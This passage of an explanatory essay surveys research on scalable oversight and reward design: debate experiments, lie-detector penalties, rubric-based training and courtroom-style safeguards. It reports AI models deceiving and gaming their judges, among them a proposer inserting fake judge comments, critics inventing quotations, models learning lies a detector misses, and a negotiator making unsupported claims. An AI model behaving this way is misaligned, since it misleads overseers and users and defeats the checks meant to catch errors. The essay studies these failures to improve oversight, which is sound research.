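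In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists re-examined questions from six widely used tests, concentrating on those that models seemed to get wrong. In the three tests that draw on published exercises, only 4 of 152 apparent failures were the model's fault. In the other 148, the question or official answer was faulty, or the grader had failed to recognise a correct answer. One model, for example, was marked wrong for writing P/(3√6) when the official answer was the equal expression √6P/18. On the physics part of a test called Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists removed flawed questions and improved the grading. An audit that starts from apparent failures won't find wrong answers that the grader accepted.

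Rejecting more right answers weakens the incentive to be correct as much as accepting more wrong ones does, because it lowers a1 in the reward formula. For the judge in the first section's example, one point of accuracy was worth 1.2 points of false approval. If she accepts only 60% of right answers instead of 90%, a point of accuracy is worth 0.6 points of false approval, the same as for the lenient judge who accepted 60% of wrong answers.

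A judge that relies on a faulty answer key rewards wrong answers wherever the key is wrong. Suppose experts wrote the key for 50 problems and got 5 of them wrong. A model that solves all 50 scores 45, while a model that repeats the experts' 5 mistakes and solves the rest scores 50. Training would favour the second model, which has learned to predict what the experts believe.

It also means that persuasive skill isn't always a threat to the truth. A model that knows more than its judge gets no reward for a surprising correct answer unless it can convince her to look again. Chandra and colleagues' experts did look again and found their own mistakes. Solving a typical problem in the set without AI would take a world expert up to about a day, while the model's answer cost less than $3, so few judges would have time to recheck every answer they doubt.

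## Does training against an opponent make honesty pay?

A listener who hears only one speaker often can't tell which claims are false. Debate rewards a second model for pointing them out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a training method. Two copies of a model each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and one copy's gain is the other's loss. After training, the developer can drop the debate and use only the opening answer.

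The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to confirm this. Their example is a choice of holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change her mind at every step, but she only has to assess the last point in dispute. Unlike lawyers in a trial, the players choose which answer to defend, and both may defend the same one.

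### What the theory assumes

The mathematical case for debate is that it can reduce a huge calculation to one small step. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below 1,024. The answer is 172, with 97 in the lower half of the range and 75 in the upper half. If Alice claims 173, at least one of her figures for the two halves must be wrong, and Bob points to it. She then has to split that half in two and give a figure for each part, and Bob again points to a wrong one. After ten halvings only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range of about a billion numbers takes 30 halvings.

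Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. If two debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only do short calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. With a single adviser, the same judge can settle only problems whose answers come with a short proof.

The theorem assumes that both players find the best possible moves and that the judge never gets the last step wrong, so Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. The honest player may also need to do a lot of computation. Bob, for example, may have to count the primes himself to know which of Alice's figures is wrong. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original framework assumes the honest side can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps.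 They designed versions in which the honest side needs far fewer steps, even against a dishonest opponent with exponentially more computing time.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Alice may also break up the problem in a way that hides her mistake from everybody. Researchers have discussed this difficulty, known as the obfuscated-arguments problem, since at least 2020. Suppose she presents an argument with 100 steps, exactly one of which is false. Bob is sure that the conclusion is wrong, but neither he nor Alice can tell which step fails. If he challenges a step at random, he has a 1% chance of picking the false one, so his challenge will almost always fail in front of the judge. The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because a correct argument with 100 steps would look the same to her. Like the litigants in Block and colleagues' experiment, Bob needs a clue about where to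 look.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks up the problem, but Bob, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each step is true. In the example, he can give every step 99%, which allows for one false step without identifying it. Alice then has to pick a step whose probability she thinks is wrong, and the debate continues on that step. If she can't tell the false step from the true ones, she can't find a large error in his probabilities. She can object that almost any step should be at 100%, but Bob is then off by only one percentage point. If she again hides a flaw among 100 steps in the next round, his error shrinks to at most a hundredth of a point.

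The guarantee holds only if a correct argument can withstand small changes in these probabilities, and many long arguments can't. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps all being true, and each independently has a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has only a 37% chance of being right. An honest prover may therefore lose with a correct argument of this kind and have to look for one that is less sensitive to such changes.

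### Debates judged by people

Irving and colleagues' own experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small program that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the researchers picked the pixels at random, the program recognised 59.4% of the digits. They then had an honest and a dishonest player take turns revealing pixels. Neither could fake a pixel, so all the evidence was verifiable. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest one had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time without that rule.

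*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a more realistic task. Two people who could read a science fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. Most participants belonged to a university debating team. The judge could not read the story, but software highlighted quotations that matched it word for word. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter.

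That comparison is deliberately harsh on the single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half of the time. But the reasons for the judges' mistakes also favour debate. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed a useful argument or quotation. With a single adviser, 52% of the mistakes happened because the adviser kept the relevant evidence from the judge. More skill should reduce the first kind of mistake and increase the second. However, Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and a single adviser when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers.

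That changed within a year because models debated better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), models debated the same kind of story before judges who could again see which quotations were genuine. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without the debate, and model judges reached 76%, compared with 48%. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive mainly by generating several speeches and keeping the best, without training the models.

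A recent experiment with people is less encouraging. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 participants each judge one debate about a detective story. They had not read the story and relied on what the debaters told them. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style that was long-winded, full of jargon, built on logical fallacies or designed to fix an early impression in the reader's mind. Such a style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

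This may make debate look weaker than it is. The researchers rewrote only the manipulative side's speeches and left its opponent's as they were, so the opponent never got to point out a new fallacy or object to the jargon. They also kept only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one model judge. Because they instructed the models to use these styles, the experiment can't show how often models would learn them through training.

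Participants also favoured whoever spoke first. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful side opened and 41% when it spoke second. The order was fixed within each of the four stories, so some of this difference may come from the stories themselves. Overall accuracy was close to chance, while judges with certified quotations and easier access to the facts reached 84% and 88%. The tasks differ too much to say how much of the gap the quotations explain.

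### Debates judged by weaker models

In practice, a model would have to do most of the judging, probably one weaker than the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested this in 2024 on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about texts and images. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser who had to defend a randomly chosen answer. But debate clearly improved on the judge answering alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Some of the success with hidden stories may therefore have come from passing on evidence, which is easier than helping a judge check reasoning it can already see.

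*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this harder case with programming problems and visual puzzles that the judge could see in full. The critic could agree with the proposer. In three of five model pairings, the judge accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong answers than when it heard only the proposer, and rejected about as many right ones. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

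Only the successful pairings had both a critic that was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and a judge that checked what the critic said, though the researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. An opponent can also make a judge less careful. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from one failed pairing, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% without a critic but in only 16–31% with one, when it mostly summarised the two sides. In all three successful pairings, nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals added nothing.

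### Rewarding models for winning

None of these experiments trained a model on the verdicts. An early attempt at Anthropic (2023) trained a model by having it debate itself, a method called self-play, but judges did not become significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first success a year later. Arnesen, Rein and Michael rewarded a small open model, Llama 3 8B, according to how confident the judge was in its side. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the speeches and the verified quotations from a story it could not read.

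Training the debaters made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, although their reward never depended on the right answer. Training a lone adviser to persuade the same judge brought no such gain. Having the judge read two opposing advisers who never saw each other's arguments closed most of the gap between debate and a lone adviser, so hearing both sides mattered more than rebuttal did. The debating model still had no reason to become more honest, because the researchers assigned its side.

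Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the model choose its answer and measured whether the answer was right. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model is the judge. At Google DeepMind, they trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used the answer key only to measure progress. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

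Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic into its solutions. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge stayed good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer. The proposer's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training. Without a critic, training past the peak would have made the model worse.

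In another test, the researchers instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the proposer ended up solving the problems about as accurately as usual. Training against a critic therefore rewarded the proposer for being right.

### Why the critic may learn to mislead

Kenton and colleagues told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but training overrode this instruction too. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge often believed it.

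This is because the reward formula gives the critic a point whenever the judge rejects an answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. The table shows how much the critic's average reward rises if it gets the judge to reject ten more of every 100 wrong answers, or ten more of every 100 right ones.

| Proposer's accuracy | Critic's gain from more rejections of wrong answers | Critic's gain from more rejections of right answers |
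|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.02 | 0.08 |

As the proposer improves, it makes fewer mistakes for the critic to expose, so the critic gains more by discrediting correct work. Successful debate training could therefore gradually undermine itself. In a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the model could already solve most of the problems before training. Its answers still improved, but its critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. That fits the table, although the two experiments also differed in the models they used and in how much reasoning they allowed.

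Kenton and colleagues limited their critic to 50 to 150 words. Without the limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. They conclude that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The drawback of a word limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

Another option is to keep the critic but not train it to win. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, explored this in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). Instead of training, they generated many answers to each of 28 questions and kept the ones the judge liked best. On programming problems, this selection made the answers less accurate without a critic and more accurate with one. Also selecting the most damaging criticisms made no measurable difference. A second round of argument helped on programming problems and visual puzzles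 but hurt on formal mathematical proofs.

Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where an untrained critic was no better than having no critic. One possible reason is that picking the best of up to 20 answers puts less pressure on a critic than long training, in which a proposer is trained against the same critic thousands of times and can learn what it misses. The evidence is too limited to settle the matter, since it comes from 28 questions and some preliminary runs.

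*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives a further, theoretical reason to be wary of rewarding only wins. It considers debaters who each aim for the best result in the worst case. For a critic, the worst case is a series of answers that the judge will accept whatever the critic says. The critic then loses every round, so by this standard saying nothing is as good as making a strong objection. In the paper's example, the debate produces many mistakes if the players follow this standard, but few if each minimises its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best strategy for the situation it actually faced. Ordinary training rewards average results, not the worst case, so the warning applies only loosely. But it shows that the critic's incentive to find errors depends on how its reward is defined, even when the game is strictly competitive.

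### Selecting for persuasion or for truth

If a developer has an answer key, selecting debaters for correct verdicts seems better than selecting them for victories. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compared the two under the same debate rules. The researchers evolved the written instructions that told a model how to argue, such as to use logical deduction, flatter the other side or lie. They did not train any models.

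The researchers began with 35 instructions for debaters, in seven styles, and ran 20 generations of debates about stories the judge couldn't see. In each generation they held a tournament, dropped the worse half of nearly every style and had a model write variations on the rest. In one version, an instruction earned points when the debater using it won. In the other, the two opposing debaters earned points as a team when the judge chose the right answer.

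The researchers then compared judges' accuracy on the questions used for selection with their accuracy on new ones. The gap was smaller for instructions selected for persuasion than for those selected for truth in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions, by up to 13.94 percentage points. Judges were often at least as accurate on new questions when instructions were selected for persuasion.

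A smaller gap between old and new questions doesn't mean higher accuracy on the new ones, though. Suppose selection for truth gives 90% on the old questions and 70% on the new ones, while selection for persuasion gives 72% and 70%. The second gap is 18 points smaller, but the judges are equally accurate on new questions. We should also expect some of the difference, because selection for persuasion never uses the answer key and so can't fit the answers. The experiment used as few as three questions, and with three, one question moves accuracy by 33 points. With 100 questions and the middle-sized model, selection for truth had a slightly smaller gap.

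The result also doesn't show that persuasion makes a model honest. Accuracy here means the accuracy of a judge who hears both sides, one of which always defends a wrong answer. In an example run, instructions based on logic led for most of the 20 generations, but those based on deception overtook them in the last two. Reedi and colleagues advise against selecting for persuasion alone because it can encourage deceptive strategies.

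### Training the judge

A judge that believes whoever speaks gives poor feedback for any of this training. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, Khan and colleagues' model judge believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time. If half of the advisers are wrong, a judge like that must accept at least 80% of the wrong answers, even if it accepts every right one. Arnesen, Rein and Michael's judge agreed with lone advisers 72% of the time before they retrained it on people's verdicts in earlier debates. The retraining made it more accurate and brought its stated confidence closer to its real success rate.

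Improving the judge may also be easier than training a critic to persuade a bad one. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train one model to recognise wrong solutions, and it learned to do so reasonably well. They trained another to convince the unchanged judge of the correct verdict, but it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change for the critic to learn from them.

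Human judges might benefit from training too. In the detective experiment, only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a manipulative style. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. These are only correlations, and people who notice manipulation or physical evidence may simply be more careful readers.

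Training a judge requires questions with known answers, although debate was meant to work without them. Anthropic's 2023 design trained the judge on such questions against a fixed set of debaters. The hope is that a judge who learns to resist bad arguments about mathematics or short stories will also resist them on questions that nobody can check. But debaters change as they train, and may find arguments that the judge has never seen. Kenton and colleagues expect the problem to be harder outside mathematics, where a judge can't use strict deduction to check an argument that sounds right.

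## Which safeguards used in courts could make such rewards track the truth?

A party trying to persuade a court must also hand over documents and answer its opponent's questions, and it risks prosecution if it lies under oath. Developers can build similar rules into a reward, and researchers have tried versions of most of them. The table pairs seven courtroom safeguards with their closest counterparts in training.

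| Safeguard in court | Failure it addresses | Counterpart in training | Evidence on the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory disclosure | Hidden evidence | The judge sees sources, logs and failed attempts | Early tests |
| Penalties for perjury | False statements | Deductions for detected falsehoods | Several experiments, mixed results |
| Cross-examination | Misleading or incomplete accounts | A critic that challenges the answer | Debate experiments, often favourable |
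| Rules excluding evidence | Material that sways more than it informs | Filters and length limits on what the judge reads | In use, but seldom tested separately |
| Burden of proof | Decisions based on thin evidence | A list of criteria that the answer must meet | Models exploit the gaps |
| Court-appointed experts | Partisan experts | A judge that looks up evidence | Fewer false claims |
| Appeal | Mistaken first decisions | Rewards based on later consequences | Good results with simulated consequences |

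Little direct evidence shows that these rules make courts more accurate. To learn whether perjury laws reduce lying, for example, researchers would have to count undetected lies as well as detected ones. Experiments with models are easier to interpret, because researchers can write a case in which they know who is lying.

### Handing over the evidence

In American civil cases, each side must give the other relevant documents on request, including damaging ones, and in criminal cases prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the defendant. These duties help with the problem of the buyer who can't tell whether a silent company has a certificate. But they can also discourage parties from gathering evidence. A manufacturer that must publish every safety test, for example, may run fewer tests. *Cross-Examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2021) cites earlier models in which decisions get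 worse when parties can't hide what they find, because they then gather less evidence.

A developer has an advantage over a court because it can save everything a model read, wrote and tried. A coding model may report only the tests its program passed, but a judge who receives the full log also sees the ones it failed. Chandna and colleagues tried a form of disclosure by giving the reward model the full story, and accuracy improved greatly only when they did.

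OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method in which the model follows its main answer with a confession that reports any instructions it broke or shortcuts it took. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), who worked on the method, compare it to a tip line where a wrongdoer can collect a reward for turning himself in and still keep the proceeds of the crime.

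A litigant who admits hiding a document is usually penalized for it. A model trained this way keeps the reward for its main answer even if it confesses, so it has less reason to stay silent. However, this means it is still rewarded when that answer misleads the judge. If the developer took that reward away after a confession, the model would again gain by confessing less. A model also can't confess to mistakes it hasn't noticed.

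### How large must a penalty for lying be?

Perjury can bring up to five years in an American federal prison, but a threat deters only those who might get caught. Suppose a false claim raises an advocate's chance of winning by 0.2, a developer audits 5% of cases, and an audit catches 80% of lies. The chance of catching a lie is then 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. If a win is worth one point, lying lowers the advocate's average reward only when the penalty exceeds 0.2 / 0.04 = 5 points. Cancelling the win is far too small a penalty, because a liar who wins 70% of the time would lose only 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028 points on average, after gaining 0.2 from the lie.

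Auditors also sometimes accuse honest advocates. If an audit catches a share c of lies and wrongly flags a share f of honest cases, then

penalty needed > 0.2 / (0.05 × (c − f))

The table shows what happens as a model's lies become harder to detect.

| Share of lies an audit catches | Penalty needed with no false accusations | Penalty needed if audits flag 5% of honest cases | Average cost per case to an honest advocate at that penalty |
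|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 wins | 5.3 wins | 0.01 wins |
| 40% | 10 wins | 11.4 wins | 0.03 wins |
| 20% | 20 wins | 26.7 wins | 0.07 wins |
| 10% | 40 wins | 80 wins | 0.20 wins |
| 5% | 80 wins | No penalty is enough | – |

When an audit catches only 10% of lies, an honest advocate loses as much to false accusations as it would gain by lying. Auditing half of all cases instead of 5% would cut every penalty in the table to a tenth, but honest advocates would still lose as much as before.

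In training, a larger penalty may not have a larger effect. The method analysed by Rad and colleagues compares several answers to the same question. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a common version, which subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose auditors catch one lie among eight answers, and the other seven all win. The caught answer then counts as −2.65 and each of the others as +0.38, whether the penalty was five points or 500. If some of those seven contain undetected lies, training reinforces them. Beyond a certain size, increasing the penalty therefore adds little, and the developer has to catch more lies instead.

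The arithmetic also assumes that a model's lies are as easy to catch as lies in general, which stops being true once the model learns which lies go undetected. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested this assumption using about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one, a chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive reply conceals that the company's app recommended unsuitable content to children.

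One experiment used a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. A truthful reply earned a reward of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share d of lies, the average lie earns 2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d, which is more than the truth earns only if d is below a third. Yet when the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies, models that learned by trying out their own replies lied more than 85% of the time, because they had learned to tell the lies it missed.

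Cundy and Gleave also found that training usually produced honest models when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. When it caught about 70%, a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original, honest model brought deception towards zero. Models trained only on a fixed set of replies had less chance to discover what the detector missed, and they lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

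It is unclear whether this would work for much more capable models. Their lies may be easier to detect from their internal activity, but the models may also need fewer examples to learn to evade a detector. A developer could keep a stricter detector out of training and use it only for audits. In one of the deceptive models, many lies fell below the alarm threshold but still scored well above truthful replies, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

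### Penalties for negotiators

A penalty for false claims can also stop a model from making true ones. In *Conversational AI for Positive-sum Retailing under Falsehood Control* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2022), a seller knew the quality of its apples, bananas and oranges, while the buyer knew only which fruit she preferred. The seller earned one point if the buyer chose the fruit that was best for the seller, and lost two points if it falsely called a fruit the best or worst.

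The researchers tested ten successive versions of the seller on 423 conversations each. Without the penalty, they made 409 claims in total about the best or worst fruit, and 131 of them (32%) were false. With the penalty, they made only four such claims, two of them false. The penalty removed nearly all the detected lies, but a seller that really had the best oranges almost never said so.

Liao and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding half a point for such expressions brought the total back to 108 claims, 30% of them false. Halving the penalty instead gave 46 claims, 26% of them false. Results varied a good deal between versions of the seller, but overall the penalties changed the number of these claims much more than the share that were true.

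This is probably because silence was easier to learn than accuracy. With a third of the claims false, a two-point penalty lowers the expected reward by about 0.64 points per claim, which is probably more than a claim adds. The seller could have avoided the penalty by comparing the fruits' quality before speaking, but it could also stop using the word "best". The comparison would be easier for current models. The detector also recognised only a few phrases, so a seller could still describe mediocre apples as fresh and juicy without a penalty.

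A more recent negotiator had penalties for many kinds of mistake. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, trained a model for Fliggy, Alibaba's travel service, to persuade hotels to lower their room prices. Their method, Reward-Enhanced Policy Optimization (REPO), combines a reward model trained on people's preferences, a model judge with a list of deductions, and simple programs that check figures and format. The judge deducts 20 points for accepting a price above the limit or offering services outside the job, and 30 for treating a manager's silence as consent. The judge's and programs' points adjust the preference score as follows:

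reward = preference score × (1 + adjustment / 100)

A deduction of 30 therefore reduces a preference score of 2 to 1.4. The largest possible deduction brings it to zero, so a persuasive reply that breaks the rules never earns a negative reward. When the preference score is negative, a deduction makes the penalty smaller under the published formula, although Zhuang and colleagues state that it should make the penalty larger. For example, a deduction of 30 turns −2 into −1.4.

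In the company's evaluation, the trained model's average rating in 30 real conversations rose from 3.43 to 4.63 out of 5, and it at least partly fixed 42 of 45 conversations that an earlier model had handled badly. But the evaluation didn't count false claims. The model's instructions forbade fabricating information and listed the target price and the current price as the only things it knew. Yet it told an e-sports hotel that several nearby e-sports hotels had already lowered their prices, in a reply that the researchers praised as better than the human example.

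That may have been true, but the published instructions gave the model no basis for the claim. The published list of deductions doesn't cover such claims, and the training examples encouraged them. In one example, annotators preferred a reply that said nearby hotels were lowering prices over one that only made a new offer. Penalties matter most for the claims that win deals, and the developer could have checked this one automatically because the travel platform lists those hotels' prices.

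### Questions from the other side

Penalties don't apply to an advocate who misleads by leaving things out. Cross-examination is supposed to expose such omissions. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called it the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but also warned that it can make the truth look false. Fluet and Lanzi note that there is little evidence about how well it works, and their own model is a reason to doubt that it works well.

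In their example, a patient sues a doctor after a treatment goes wrong. Some patients have an old medical record of a condition that would explain the harm without any mistake by the doctor. These patients don't mention the record, but the doctor's side can search for it and usually finds it. Without cross-examination, the court decides 20.9% of cases wrongly.

Now suppose the doctor's lawyer can cross-examine the patient. Patients who are hiding a record always look evasive, but so do some who have nothing to hide. Questioning costs less than searching for records, so the lawyer stops searching. The lawyer also chooses questions that make 92.3% of the patients with no record look evasive, because the court will still side with the doctor when they do. The patient now wins 36.9% of cases instead of 88.1%, and the court's error rate rises to 33.4% because the lawyer raises doubts instead of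 finding evidence.

Courts limit this by letting the patient's lawyer ask further questions. In another of Fluet and Lanzi's examples, the court is right in 73.7% of cases without questioning, in 70.2–72.1% with cross-examination alone, and in 73.3–74.4% when both lawyers may ask questions. These figures depend on the assumptions, but allowing further questions improved accuracy over cross-examination alone in every version they tried.

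The critic in a debate acts as a cross-examiner, and training a model against one can make honesty the better strategy. But a critic that earns points for every rejection has the same incentive as the doctor's lawyer, as Kenton and colleagues' experiment showed. A developer could instead reward critics only for objections that the judge can check, such as an input that makes a program fail. Critics would still have an incentive to look for evidence, though some valid objections are hard to prove.

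### What the judge may read, and who must prove what

Rules of evidence keep some material from jurors because it may sway them more than it informs them. For example, courts often exclude hearsay, a report of what somebody said outside court, because nobody can question the person who said it. Developers can delete such material before a judge model reads it, whereas jurors sometimes hear an improper remark before the court can exclude it. Such a filter might have caught the fake comments from the judge that the proposer in Kenton and colleagues' study inserted into its solutions. The study's word limit for critics also worked somewhat like an exclusion rule. As in court, rules that exclude misleading material also exclude some that would have helped.

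The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. A heavier burden usually reduces one kind of error but increases the other, much as Spencer's juries convicted fewer innocent defendants than trial judges would have but acquitted more guilty ones. In the reward formula, a heavier burden lowers approvals of both right answers (a1) and wrong answers (a0), so it strengthens the incentive to be right only if wrong answers lose more approvals than right ones do.

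A plaintiff typically has to prove each element of a claim separately. Developers similarly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model judge checks one by one. A medical rubric might require an answer to name the likely cause, mention a side effect and advise seeing a doctor. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge. They then had three leading models mark the answers again.

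On the medical questions, the weak judge became easier to fool as training went on. Early in training, all three leading models rejected 39% of the criteria it had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the strong judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, similar to a court letting plaintiffs win without proving their case. In about a third of wrong credits, the answer met only part of the criterion, in another third it never stated what the judge credited, and in the rest it made a related but different point.

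Even the strong judge couldn't compensate for one-sided rubrics. The leading models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the medical rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while under 9% went to checking for errors or unwanted content.

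In court, a plaintiff who proves every element can still lose if the defendant proves a defence, such as consent. These rubrics had many elements and almost no defences. This imbalance may not be the whole explanation, because the researchers didn't retrain the model with more balanced rubrics, and their final judges were also models.

Other researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model can't adapt to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives judges known biases to see when a model begins to exploit them. All three assume that a model will exploit flaws in the rubric or its judge, much as lawyers look for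 loopholes in a statute.

### A judge with her own sources

Hired experts tend to favour the side that pays them. A court can avoid this by appointing its own expert, although American federal judges seldom do. The equivalent in training is a judge that looks up the facts. Chen and colleagues collected up to ten web pages for each training question. A second model compared each answer with the most relevant passages and gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

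Training with this reward cut the share of false claims in the model's longer answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. When the judge only rated the general quality of answers and looked nothing up, training raised the share slightly, from 61.9% to 65.4%. The model also kept giving correct information, unlike in the fruit seller case, where the improvement came from silencing it. In short biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

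The model could still game the reward. When the penalty for moving away from the original model was too weak, the trained model avoided contradictions by writing very short, uninformative answers. When the penalty was stronger, it mostly gave up claims it would have got wrong. On a set of short factual questions, it learned to say "I don't know" 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

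This reward gives the model the benefit of the doubt, because a claim passes if the documents don't mention it. Chen and colleagues compared it with a reward that put the burden of proof on the model by giving credit for the share of claims the documents supported. The second reward cut false claims almost as much, to 40.6%, but the model's answers became vaguer, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2. With the lenient reward, the score was 53.9. The two rewards also differed in whether they gave partial credit, and changing either feature alone didn't solve the problem.

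Giving uncontradicted claims the benefit of the doubt is reasonable for questions about well-known people, where a false claim will often contradict some web page. It would be much riskier in a negotiation or a lawsuit. No public document records a seller's lowest acceptable price or what a witness saw, so a lie about either would be accepted.

Such a judge also needs to read documents correctly. In *EG-GRPO* (2026), human reviewers checked a model judge's decisions on whether retrieved documents supported 67 claims, and found 91% of them correct. That is encouraging, although the claims came from only ten searches. Training would also reward a model for finding the kinds of claim that the judge gets wrong.

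### Waiting for the consequences

An appeal can correct a court's first decision, but appeal courts mostly review legal errors and seldom hear the evidence again. Exonerations of people sentenced to death took about ten years on average. A developer can't wait that long to reward a model, but some consequences appear sooner. For example, a customer soon learns whether a new television has the features the assistant promised.

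In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on simulated consequences. Each customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and only the assistant could see the products' features. A model playing the customer rated one version of the assistant straight after the conversation, and the other only after being told whether the chosen product met the requirement. The researchers then tested both assistants with 200 people.

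| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who saw only those would have had no reason to choose the more honest assistant. The later ratings work better because the assistant can't change a television's resolution by exaggerating it. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when a model simulates the outcome, provided it doesn't rely on what the assistant said. But a simulation can only be as accurate as the facts it uses. The researchers had a complete table of product features, and most disputes have no such record.

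Later feedback can also miss one kind of error. In the test with people, only buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, so an assistant that wrongly talked somebody out of a good purchase would have kept its rating. Courts have a similar gap, since American prosecutors generally can't appeal an acquittal.

The truth about a decision seldom emerges later, but the audit arithmetic shows that a developer doesn't need it for every case. If it emerges for 5% of decisions, those can serve as audits. However, they won't be a random 5%. For example, a buyer is more likely to discover a hidden crash if the car breaks down, so a model might learn to lie mainly about cars that will probably keep running. A developer would do better to choose some cases at random and pay for a thorough investigation of each.

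### Advocates and advisers

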